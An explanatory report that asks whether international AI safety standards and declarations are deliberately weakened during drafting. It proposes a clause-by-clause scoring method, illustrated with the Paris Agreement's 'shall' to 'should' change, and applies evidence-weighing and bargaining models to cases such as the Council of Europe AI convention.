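# Are commitments deliberately weakened in international AI safety standard-setting?

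## What it means to weaken a commitment, and who writes international AI standards

Since 2018, governments, companies and standards committees have negotiated a series of international texts on the safety of artificial intelligence. Engineers and other specialists write the technical standards, and governments agree on the principles, codes of conduct and summit declarations. The wording of all these texts changes between the first draft and the last. In an invented example, "developers shall test a model for dangerous capabilities before release" might become "developers should consider testing, as appropriate". The question in this report is whether such weakening is deliberate.

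In this report, *dilution* is any change that reduces what a commitment requires of those it addresses, whatever the reason. *Strategic dilution* is dilution that an identifiable participant sought in order to escape or reduce an obligation. The invented example is plainly dilution, but whether it is strategic depends on facts outside the text, because the same wording could have different causes. The drafters may have softened the sentence because no reliable test existed, because one government had no power to bind private firms, or because a developer that would have failed the test had an ally in the negotiations.

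### Four conditions

A finding of strategic dilution requires four things: a stronger text that was really available, a weaker result, a participant who pushed for the change, and a motive that explains the push better than rival explanations do. Without all four, we can say at most that a text is weak or that it became weaker.

The stronger text has to be one that the negotiators could have adopted, such as a circulated draft, an expert group's proposal or an amendment with some support. A campaign group's model treaty does not count, however good it is. Finding such a text is often the hardest part. In February 2026, for example, governments endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. One earlier version is available, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The Council's secretariat sent this draft to national delegations on 10 February. The final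 text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, corrects some grammar and spelling, adds the list of endorsers and changes almost nothing else. But the secretariat had labelled its draft "revised", so there was a still earlier version, and any bargaining over substance had probably happened by then.

A result counts as weaker only if the text as a whole is weaker. Negotiators may drop "shall" from a clause in exchange for a deadline or an outside reviewer, so a fair comparison scores the full text on several measures instead of counting softened verbs.

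The third condition, that a participant pushed for the weaker text, is hard to verify because standards bodies usually decide by consensus, which means adoption without sustained opposition. One determined objector can get a text weakened to a version that everyone else then accepts, and the public record will show only that everyone accepted it. Written comments, proposed amendments, leaked positions and testimony from participants can all provide the missing evidence. An interest in a weaker text is not enough on its own, since many participants have such an interest and never act on it.

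Most accusations of deliberate weakening are weakest on motive. Koremenos (2014), a political scientist who studies the design of treaties, gives three explanations for why a treaty might lack a provision that looks useful, such as a procedure for settling disputes. The problem may not have called for it. Another feature may serve the same purpose; for example, very precise wording can leave little for a tribunal to interpret. Or states may have left the provision out on purpose although it would have helped. Only the third explanation could amount to strategic dilution. Commitments can also weaken without anyone intending it. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting at which AI policy specialists discussed how efforts to harmonise rules can drift toward a lowest common denominator.

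### The four forums

**ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** (SC 42) is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national bodies that each represent a country, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany. SC 42 dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI runs the secretariat, and the leaders of the working groups come from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and elsewhere. National bodies vote on whether to start a project, then comment and vote on successive drafts. The standards are voluntary. SC 42 had published six standards by the end of 2020, and ISO now credits it with 59 that serve the UN's development goals. ISO's public page for the committee also lists dozens of outside organisations in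 liaison with it, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. However, the working documents require a login, so outsiders usually cannot look up which country asked for a deletion.

The **Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)** is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Its main AI text is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out a proposal. The OECD's digital policy committee turned the proposal into a draft Recommendation and approved it in March, and the Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it in May. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to it.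 A Recommendation is not legally binding, though the OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. The Council can also adopt a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain.

The **G7** is an informal group of seven governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. It has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One member holds the presidency each year, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. According to *About G7*, the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts in advance, and the leaders issue them as joint statements, usually by consensus. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes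 the group's decisions as not legally binding but politically weighty, because other countries and international organisations look to them. The group's main AI safety text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, dates from Japan's presidency in 2023. It offers developers "voluntary guidance" on actions that they "should follow".

The **AI summits** are the loosest of the four, with no treaty or permanent organisation behind them. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The host government leads the drafting of a declaration, and each country then decides whether to endorse it. None of the declarations creates a legal duty. The New Delhi declaration has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and a UN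 agricultural fund. Companies have issued separate pledges at some of the meetings. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, and Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, wants it to deal with international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

### Hard law, soft law and the choice of form

Almost none of these texts was ever binding, so the usual complaint that someone turned a duty into a suggestion rarely applies. More often, the question is whether someone removed substance from a voluntary text.

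Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise, legally binding obligations with a third party to interpret and apply them. Soft law begins where a text falls short on obligation, precision or delegation (the role given to the third party). Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the same scheme and point out that even a binding treaty can be soft if its wording is so vague that the parties may do as they please. Many lawyers object that a text either binds or does not, and Shaffer and Pollack grant that judges have to see it that way. Negotiators see a scale because they can make a text harder or softer. For AI texts, it is simplest to use "binding" in the lawyer's sense and "soft law" for agreed texts, such as declarations, principles and codes, that create expectations but no legal duty.

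Non-binding commitments vary a lot in strength. Under the OECD Recommendation, those who build and run AI systems "should ensure traceability" of their datasets, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse a system's outputs. Someone could check whether a company has done this. In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Replacing the first kind of wording with the second would weaken a commitment, even though neither text is binding.

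Choosing a voluntary form can itself weaken a commitment, but it can also be sensible. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman asks why rational states would make their agreements easier to break. When a firm breaks a domestic contract, it pays damages, and the other side receives what the firm loses. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, and no other state gains what it loses. Devices that make an agreement more credible therefore improve compliance but increase the parties' combined loss when a violation does occur, and Guzman argues that the parties have to balance these two effects.

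A little algebra makes the balance plain. Suppose the chance of compliance is *p* under a voluntary text and *q*, which is higher, under a binding one. Let *B* be the joint benefit of compliance and *L* the extra joint loss when someone violates the binding text. The binding form is worth having when

(*q* − *p*) × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 and *B* = 10, the left side is 2. The parties should bind themselves if *L* is 5, which makes the right side 1, but not if *L* is 15, which makes it 3. Governments may honestly conclude that they are in the second case if they cannot foresee what AI systems will do in three years and so expect to miss some targets through no fault of their own.

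Shaffer and Pollack collect other advantages of soft law from earlier work. It is quicker and easier to negotiate, it intrudes less on sovereignty, and governments may promise more when they do not fear a lawsuit. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, likewise treats an agreement's legal form, how much it demands, and how compliance is checked as separate choices. Some agreements demand deep changes in policy, while others only confirm what states already do. Giving up the binding form may even allow a more demanding text, in which case calling the outcome dilution would be wrong, or at least premature.

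A voluntary form is therefore little evidence of deliberate weakening unless someone shows that a binding one was considered and that a participant worked to remove it. The OECD has the power to issue binding Decisions, but that does not show that any government proposed using it for AI. For the New Delhi declaration, the records suggest that the form was chosen early. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), an entry in its register of EU documents, shows that on 15 January the European Commission used the EU's procedure for non-binding instruments to give notice that it would join talks on the declaration. The EU, at least, entered the talks on the assumption that the declaration would be non-binding. A choice made that early is hard to investigate because there is no stronger draft to compare with the final text.

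Shaffer and Pollack argue that states and private actors who are unhappy with existing rules sometimes promote new, softer ones to undermine them. Their example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. They expect this where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs of a rule. A government or company that dislikes a strict AI law could similarly cite an undemanding international standard as the norm and present the law as a departure from it.

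### How a voluntary text acquires force

Voluntary texts are worth this trouble because they often have consequences when other people build on them.

Procurement is the simplest route. A hospital or ministry that buys an AI system can write a voluntary standard into the contract, which makes it binding on the supplier. Certificates make this easier, since the buyer can ask for one instead of inspecting the supplier. In late 2022, SC 42 agreed to launch a ballot on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the internal processes an organisation uses to run its AI work.

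Voluntary standards can also matter in court. A judge deciding what a binding but vague phrase such as "reasonable care" requires may look at what recognised standards recommend. Shaffer and Pollack note that a non-binding instrument can influence how a judge reads a binding one. Deleting a safety measure from a voluntary code could therefore weaken a later claim that a careful developer would have taken that measure.

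Trade law gives technical standards more formal weight. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that wants stricter product rules may therefore have to justify them, although it is unsettled how far this applies to AI software and services. Shaffer and Pollack find that such links "harden" soft law and change how people negotiate it. Once a voluntary text can matter in a trade dispute, delegates share less information and bargain harder over the wording.

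The last route is legislation that cites or borrows from a voluntary text. In the European Union, lawmakers set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. When the EU cites a European standard in support of a law, it becomes a *harmonised standard*, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with that law. The European committee CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 writes these standards for AI. SC 42 cooperates with it under the Vienna Agreement, and in 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for projects the two could develop jointly. Tanner and colleagues also describe the reporting framework built on the G7 code as a "hook" that can connect to the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act. A delegate who changes "shall" to "should" in a voluntary document may therefore be weakening a legal requirement that takes effect years later in another jurisdiction.

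## How to measure whether a text became weaker

Two careful readers can compare the same drafts and disagree about whether the later one is weaker, especially if one of them took part in the talks. A fixed procedure still requires judgement, but a second person can repeat it and see where the two of them differ. It has five steps:

1. Choose two comparable versions of the text.
2. Pair their clauses.
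3. Score each pair on the same list of measures.
4. Ask a second person to score the pairs independently.
5. Report the changes in both directions.

The Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of December 2015, is a useful worked example because it has a good set of public drafts, which few AI texts have. One of its clauses changed by a single word in the last hours of the talks.

### Choosing versions and pairing clauses

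Two versions are comparable if they are both complete and are the same kind of document. The choice of the earlier version, or baseline, can decide the result, so the scorer should choose it before looking for changes and should try more than one if several drafts survive. Versions can also be easy to confuse. The UN's library lists the last Paris draft and the adopted text under the same title, UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Paris Agreement* (2015), and only the suffix "Rev.1" in the document number distinguishes them.

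The scorer should pair clauses by subject, because their numbers change between drafts. The paragraph on which countries should lead in cutting emissions is Article 3.3 in UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), dated 10 December, and Article 4.4 in the draft from two days later. A clause that appears in only one draft is a deletion or an addition, and both count. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in a German newsletter on safety standards, suggest that committees may do better to drop an unnecessary requirement. The scorer still marks such a deletion as a weakening, because the reason for a change is a separate question.

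Moving a clause can also weaken it, even if its wording stays the same. The current edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2021), which sets the drafting rules for all ISO and IEC standards, distinguishes normative parts, which contain the provisions, from informative parts, which only help the reader. If a committee moves a safety test from a normative clause to an informative annex, a company can skip the test and still claim to follow the standard. Publishing the document as a Technical Report instead of a standard has the same effect on all its provisions, because a Technical Report may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

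Some changes only tidy the text and score zero. UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement* lists several, such as changing "Article 9, 10 and 11" to "Articles 9, 10 and 11". The scorer still has to judge the change itself, whatever the negotiators called it.

### Seven measures

Three of the measures come from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). Each is a matter of degree and can change while the others stay the same.

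**Obligation** is how firmly the text commits those it addresses. On the scale that Abbott and colleagues propose, an unconditional legal duty ranks highest, followed by duties with escape clauses, wording that only urges action (a treaty asking governments to "endeavor" to do something), and then recommendations and guidelines. Express denials of any intention to be legally bound rank lowest.

**Precision** is how little room the text leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. It ranges from rules that raise only narrow questions of interpretation to wording so loose that nobody can tell whether conduct complies. For this reason, ISO/IEC prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements. But a more precise rule is not always more demanding. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour, so a "drive slowly" sign may slow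 them down but a limit of 55 will not.

**Delegation** is how much authority the text gives a third party to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. It ranges from pure political bargaining to a court with binding powers. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

These measures describe a commitment's legal form. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out how much a rule demands, since a declaration and a treaty can have identical content. A text could therefore keep its score on all three and still ask for much less. Four more measures cover most of that gap:

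- **Addressees:** who has to act. "All developers" might become "developers of the most advanced systems".
- **Coverage:** which systems, risks or activities the clause includes, and how large any target is. "Before and after release" might become "before release".
- **Deadline:** when they have to act. "By December 2027" might become "in due course".
- **Checking:** what information the clause makes available to outsiders. "Publish the results" might become "keep a record of the results".

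Checking is separate from delegation because a company can publish its test results without anyone having the authority to judge them.

For each pair of clauses, the scorer marks every measure as weaker (−1), unchanged (0) or stronger (+1). A caveat counts under whichever measure it loosens, so "where feasible" usually lowers obligation and "for selected systems" lowers coverage. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, describe caveats, options and vagueness as the usual ways negotiators make wording flexible. To test whether such wording matters, they studied an agreement that governments had almost no chance to dilute. In a summary for general readers, they report that firm standards can change what states do even if the agreement is not binding, while weak recommendations on controversial points at best do not help and may draw effort towards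 the firmer clauses.

### A ladder of verbs

The obligation scale is too coarse for AI texts. Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 as low on all three of their measures and technical standards as high only on precision. Most of the AI texts would fall on the bottom two steps of the obligation scale, so the scale would not show a change from "should" to "note". A finer scale can use the *operative verb*, the verb that states the commitment.

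| Step | Operative verb | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | shall | states a requirement |
| 5 | will, commit to, undertake to | makes a promise |
| 4 | should | recommends an action |
| 3 | aim to, strive to, endeavour to | offers effort, without promising a result |
| 2 | are encouraged to, are invited to | makes a request that the addressee may decline |
| 1 | may, welcome, recognise | permits or approves, but asks for nothing |
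| 0 | note, take note of | acknowledges that something exists |

The order is a convention, and people could reasonably swap some neighbouring steps. The gaps between steps are not equal, so averaging the numbers makes no sense. They show only whether a verb was replaced with a stronger or weaker one. If a clause has two verbs, as in "should aim to", the clause gets the score of the weaker one.

Technical standards take less guesswork to interpret because ISO/IEC define the verbs used in them. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to meet in full to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one course is particularly suitable but others remain open. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses possibility or ability. Drafters are to use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national law, and not in place of "shall".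 According to a summary of the changes by IEC (2021), the 2021 edition of the rules restricts drafters to the listed verbal forms and no longer allows negative permissions such as "may not", which a reader could take to mean either "does not have to" or "is forbidden to".

Scores for treaties and voluntary standards are not comparable, because "shall" in a treaty binds the parties, while in a voluntary standard it binds only those who choose or are required to follow it. The meaning of "will" also depends on the document. In a summit declaration or a company pledge it is a promise, but the engineering style rules in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* allow it only for statements of fact.

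### Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement

The draft of 10 December 2015 said that developed countries "should continue to take the lead". It added that countries with an absolute, economy-wide target (one for total emissions across all sectors) should continue to have one, and that all countries should aim for one over time.

The next draft, issued on 12 December, was firmer (UNFCCC, 2015). Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". Developing countries "should" continue to increase their efforts and "are encouraged" to move towards economy-wide targets.

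Delegates received this draft at about 1.30 pm, according to Raman and Chiew's *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*. Todd Stern, the American envoy, says in WAMC's *U.S. Envoy Calls Deal An Important Start In Fight Against Climate Change* (2015) that he spotted "shall" while leafing through the printout. Negotiators argued about it on the conference floor. E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* reports that shortly after 7 pm an official read out a list of typographical corrections, including the change from "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

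The table scores the commitment of developed countries in the adopted text against both drafts.

| Measure | Compared with 12 December | Compared with 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation (verb) | weaker: "shall" (6) to "should" (4) | unchanged: "should" |
| Precision | unchanged | stronger: the clause now says how to take the lead |
| Delegation | unchanged: none | unchanged: none |
| Addressees | unchanged | unclear: all developed countries, instead of those with past targets |
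| Coverage | unchanged | stronger: targets that only limit emissions no longer suffice |
| Deadline | unchanged: none | unchanged: none |
| Checking | unchanged: none in this clause | unchanged: none in this clause |

The clause was weaker than that afternoon's draft on one measure and stronger on none. Compared with the draft from two days earlier, it was somewhat stronger for developed countries, but for developing countries it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It added a recommendation that developing countries keep increasing their efforts, but it weakened the verb on economy-wide targets from "should aim" to "are encouraged" and dropped the condition that those targets be absolute.

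The fairer comparison depends on whether "shall" was ever a genuine proposal. King (2015), who reported from the hall, writes that earlier versions had "should". British, American and UN officials told him that "shall" was a mistake, but a Malaysian negotiator, Gurdial Singh, insisted that delegates had discussed the wording late the night before. An honest report would give both baselines.

Changing "shall" to "should" had a real legal effect, though a narrower one than the drama suggests. A developed country that joins the treaty and then sets no economy-wide absolute target only ignores a recommendation, whereas under "shall" it would have broken international law. The change also removed a legal distinction between developed countries, which had "shall" in the afternoon draft, and developing countries, which had "should". The wording mattered in American law too. The Hill's *Negotiator*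 reports that the United States wanted "should" because a legally binding deal would have had to go to a hostile Congress for ratification.

Neither version set a figure for any country's emissions cuts, and other duties remained. Under Article 4.2, each country "shall" prepare and maintain a national contribution and pursue domestic measures to achieve it. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, calls these obligations of conduct, meaning that a country has to make the effort, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that developed countries also have a binding duty under the 1992 climate convention to adopt policies that limit their emissions. The court added that clauses with "shall" remain binding even where they leave governments some discretion.

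### Checking the scores with a second person

The second scorer should work from the same instructions without seeing the first set of scores. Hiding which version came first also helps, since a scorer who expects weakening will tend to find it.

The simplest check is the share of pairs on which the two agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

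κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each person uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people sort 50 pairs into "weaker" and "not weaker". They agree on "weaker" for 15 pairs and on "not weaker" for 25. They disagree on the other 10, and each person labels 5 of those "weaker". Observed agreement is 40/50, or 0.80. Each person labels 20 of the 50 pairs "weaker", a share of 0.4, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. By a common rule of thumb, this is moderate agreement, and values above 0.6 are substantial.

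Raw agreement is most misleading when few clauses change, which is normal for late drafts. Suppose two scorers compare 50 pairs of clauses. They agree on "not weaker" for 45 pairs and on "weaker" for 1, and each scorer alone calls 2 of the remaining 4 "weaker". They agree on 92% of the pairs, but kappa is only about 0.29 because they agree on just 1 of the 5 pairs that either of them called "weaker". With three categories, a weighted kappa can treat "weaker" against "stronger" as a worse disagreement than "weaker" against "unchanged". The scorers can then settle on final scores through discussion, but they should publish the kappa from before that discussion.

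### Reporting both directions

The report should state how many clauses became weaker, became stronger or stayed the same on each measure, and it should quote the important ones. A single net score would hide cases where negotiators weakened one clause in exchange for strengthening another. It would also add together precision and delegation, although *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that more of one can mean less of the other. Abbott and colleagues describe how, in the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime to avoid giving the court broad authority. Scoring that proposal on precision alone would have counted it as a strengthening.

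### Word counts and their traps

Counting words is faster than pairing clauses and is useful for a first look at a long text or a large set of texts. The usual measure is how often a word such as "shall" appears per 1,000 words, which allows for differences in length.

The rate of "shall" per 1,000 words adjusts for a text's length but not for which uses were removed. If a draft of 8,000 words uses "shall" 40 times and the final text of 2,000 words uses it 16 times, the count falls by more than half, but the rate rises from 5 to 8 per 1,000 words. Neither number shows whether the 24 lost uses were repetition or the main duties.

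Counts also give every use of "shall" the same weight. In the Paris draft of 12 December, Article 4 has about 840 words and 15 uses of "shall". Replacing the most disputed one lowers the rate only from about 18 to about 17 per 1,000 words. Some of the others put duties on the secretariat, not on countries. Another, in Article 4.5, states that support "shall be provided" to developing countries, but who provides it is left to other articles. The count can also rise without adding any obligation. The draft of 10 December stated that certain definitions "apply", and two days later this became "shall apply". In technical standards, a search for "shall" also misses requirements written as imperatives, such as "switch on the recorder".

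Comparing word counts from different kinds of text can create false trends. The file that contains the Paris Agreement opens with a 140-paragraph conference decision, whose typical verbs are "decides", "requests" and "invites". "Shall" would therefore appear far less often per 1,000 words in the whole file than in an earlier draft of the treaty alone, even if no clause had changed. The same problem arises if one summit's total includes an annex or company pledges and the next summit's does not, so counts for the summit declarations need to cover the same kind of text each time.

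Finally, some words appear in a text only to be negated. The Paris decision states that the treaty's article on loss and damage does not "provide a basis for any liability or compensation". A keyword search would count "liability" and "compensation" once each, even though the sentence rules both out. Counting "binding" in "non-binding" causes the same error, so anyone who counts words has to read each match in its sentence.

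## How to tell deliberate weakening from ordinary compromise

Once a comparison of drafts has shown that a text became weaker, someone still has to explain the change. Six innocent explanations are common enough to check every time:

- Sincere disagreement. Some people think strict rules for new technology do more harm than good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general laws on harm, fraud and contracts already cover AI, and that rules written early for one technology protect established firms and age badly. A delegate who believes this will oppose a strict text without having any company to protect.
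- The price of more signatories. The drafters weaken a clause because countries they want in the agreement would otherwise stay out.
- Legal tidying. Lawyers bring a clause into line with the rest of the text. Several officials gave this explanation for the change from "shall" to "should" in the Paris Agreement.
- New evidence. A safety test turns out not to work, or a risk looks smaller than it did.
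- A change of government. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration three weeks after a new president took office.
- A host with other priorities. The government that drafts the text cares more about investment or access to AI, and safety gets less room.

Each explanation should leave different evidence. Sincere opponents tend to object in every forum, even to rules that would hurt only their competitors. Tidying the wording strengthens some passages as well as weakening others. If new evidence prompted the weakening, the weakening should come after it. A new government usually changes its position on many subjects at once. A host government's priorities should already be visible in the first draft, before other governments have commented.

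Appeals to missing evidence are harder to judge. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell describe a varied group of politicians and researchers who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used the same demand to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, which suggests a test. A delegate who thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a hard limit should object less to a duty to report test results. If the delegate opposes that as well, lack of evidence is probably not the whole reason.

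### Why the text cannot reveal a bluff

A simple bargaining model shows why outsiders need evidence beyond the text. Three governments negotiate over how strict an agreement should be, on a scale where 0 means no agreement. Each has an ideal strictness and likes a text less the further it is from that ideal, in either direction. A government whose ideal is *x* will therefore accept any text up to 2*x*, because 2*x* is as far from its ideal as no agreement is.

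| Government | Ideal strictness | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 16 |

Under unanimity, the highest level the text can reach is A's limit of 4. B and C both prefer 4 to anything lower and will push for it.

If A pretends that its ideal is 1, and B and C believe this, they expect A to reject anything above 2. The text then stops at 2, which is what A wanted. A has no reason to exaggerate further, because with a pretended ideal of 0.5 the text would stop at 1, which A likes less.

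An outsider sees a text at 2 and a delegation that said it could go no further. A government whose ideal really was 1 would have made the same statement and produced the same text. The drafts would also look the same, with a stricter proposal from B or C replaced by 2.

B and C could insist on 4 to find out whether A is bluffing, but this is risky. Let *p* be the probability that A is honest. If B accepts 2, it ends up 3 short of its ideal. If it insists on 4, it ends up 1 short when A is bluffing and 5 short when A is honest and walks out. The expected shortfall from insisting is

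(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 5 = 1 + 4*p*,

which is less than 3 only if *p* is below 0.5. The same calculation for C gives the same threshold. Governments that see a 40% chance of a bluff will therefore give in, and the record will contain no confrontation for a historian to find.

Trading between clauses makes bluffing easier to hide, since a country can also present a point it does not care about as a painful concession. Evidence of its real limit has to come from outside the negotiation, such as its instructions to delegates, what it told its parliament, or what it accepted in another forum.

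### Depth against breadth

B and C could also go ahead without A, and might settle at 6.5, halfway between their ideals. A crude measure of a text's effect is its strictness multiplied by the amount of AI development it covers. If A is home to four times as much AI development as either of the others, an agreement among all three at 4 scores 4 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 24, while the stricter agreement without A scores 6.5 × (1 + 1) = 13. By this measure, including A is well worth the weaker wording. But if A gets the text lowered to 2 by bluffing, the score falls to 12, and B and C would have done slightly better alone.

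This is the trade-off between depth, meaning how much an agreement requires, and breadth, meaning how many join. A broad agreement can look more successful than it is. Some scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even without much enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states may comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from that course. The three political scientists expected deep agreements to need more enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

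In an invented example, ten developers each test 80% of their new models for dangerous capabilities. If a code requires 75%, all ten comply without changing anything. If the code instead requires 95%, six comply and the other four reach only 85%. Compliance is then just 60%, but the average share of models tested has risen by 11 percentage points. A government's report of full compliance with a voluntary AI code therefore does not show that the code had any effect.

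Defenders of broad, shallow agreements have several replies. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) attribute most violations to unclear wording, limited capacity and the time that change takes. They argue that regular reporting and discussion can improve behaviour where threats would not. A shallow agreement can provide a forum for this, and some weak texts have later been strengthened. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) shows that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on every member having to accept the same level of commitment. If levels can differ, a reluctant country can join without weakening the others' commitments.

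These replies are stronger where the text gives members a way to do more later, or lets keen members go further now, than where it sets a single low standard for everyone and requires no reporting. Neither side can settle whether a particular concession was necessary, because that depends on whether the reluctant country was bluffing.

### Weighing the evidence

Process tracing is the usual way to investigate a single case. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for evidence that is much more likely under one than under the others. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true.

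Suppose a delegation blocked a testing requirement, saying that its national law ruled the requirement out. An investigator starts with a 30% probability that this was a bluff, or odds of 3 to 7. The statement itself barely changes those odds, since an honest delegation and a bluffing one would both make it. The investigator then learns that the same government accepted a similar requirement in a trade agreement that year. The investigator expects to find something like this in 40% of bluffs and 10% of honest cases, so the discovery multiplies the odds by 4. They become 12 to 7, which raises the probability of a bluff to 63%.

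A leaked instruction that let the delegates accept the requirement "if pressed" would be far stronger evidence of a bluff. Suppose such an instruction surfaces in 10% of bluffs and in 0.5% of honest cases, where it turns out to mean something else. Finding one would then be 20 times as likely if the delegates were bluffing, and would raise the probability of a bluff from 63% to 97%. Searching and finding none would lower it only to 61%, because most bluffs never produce a leak.

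All these percentages are judgements, and writing them down mainly helps others see where they disagree. The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so five news reports that rely on the same anonymous official should be treated as one piece of evidence.

For showing that a participant weakened a text on purpose, the common kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

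1. Internal papers, such as negotiating instructions or a company's strategy memo. They can show motive, and their writers usually did not expect outsiders to read them.
2. Attributed amendments and written comments. They show who wanted a change, but the stated reason may be a pretext.
3. Leaked drafts. They show what stronger text existed and roughly when it disappeared, but seldom who removed it.
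4. Participants' accounts. They can cover both the sequence of events and the motives, but participants forget things and have reputations to protect.
5. Mere interest, meaning that someone stood to gain from the weaker text.

The weakest evidence that a rule was deliberately diluted is that a group had an interest in diluting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator.

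Research on how AI companies influence policy still relies mostly on participants' accounts. For an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of the information that policymakers receive. The experts worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others.

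The study provides a useful list of channels to investigate. It cannot show how often companies succeed, because it records what 17 people believed and does not trace particular clauses from a company's proposal to a final text. It also concerns American policy, not international negotiations. One of the channels, control of information, looks less important in documents than in the interviews. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government dockets related to AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. They found little sign that companies control regulators through public comments alone, but companies may still control information in private meetings, which leave no such comments.

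### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty is a good test case because several drafts are public and the main dispute, over private companies, is easy to follow from one draft to the next.

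The committee's chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in June 2022. It required countries to apply the treaty to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January 2023, kept that phrase. By the end of the year the negotiators had split. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained three options:

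- Option A applied the treaty to everyone.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked countries to take "appropriate steps" on other private entities.
- Option C also applied it to everyone, but let countries deal with the risks from private entities "progressively".

The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the organisation's ministers adopted it in May. Under Article 3, countries must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each country must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to private actors or by taking other appropriate measures.

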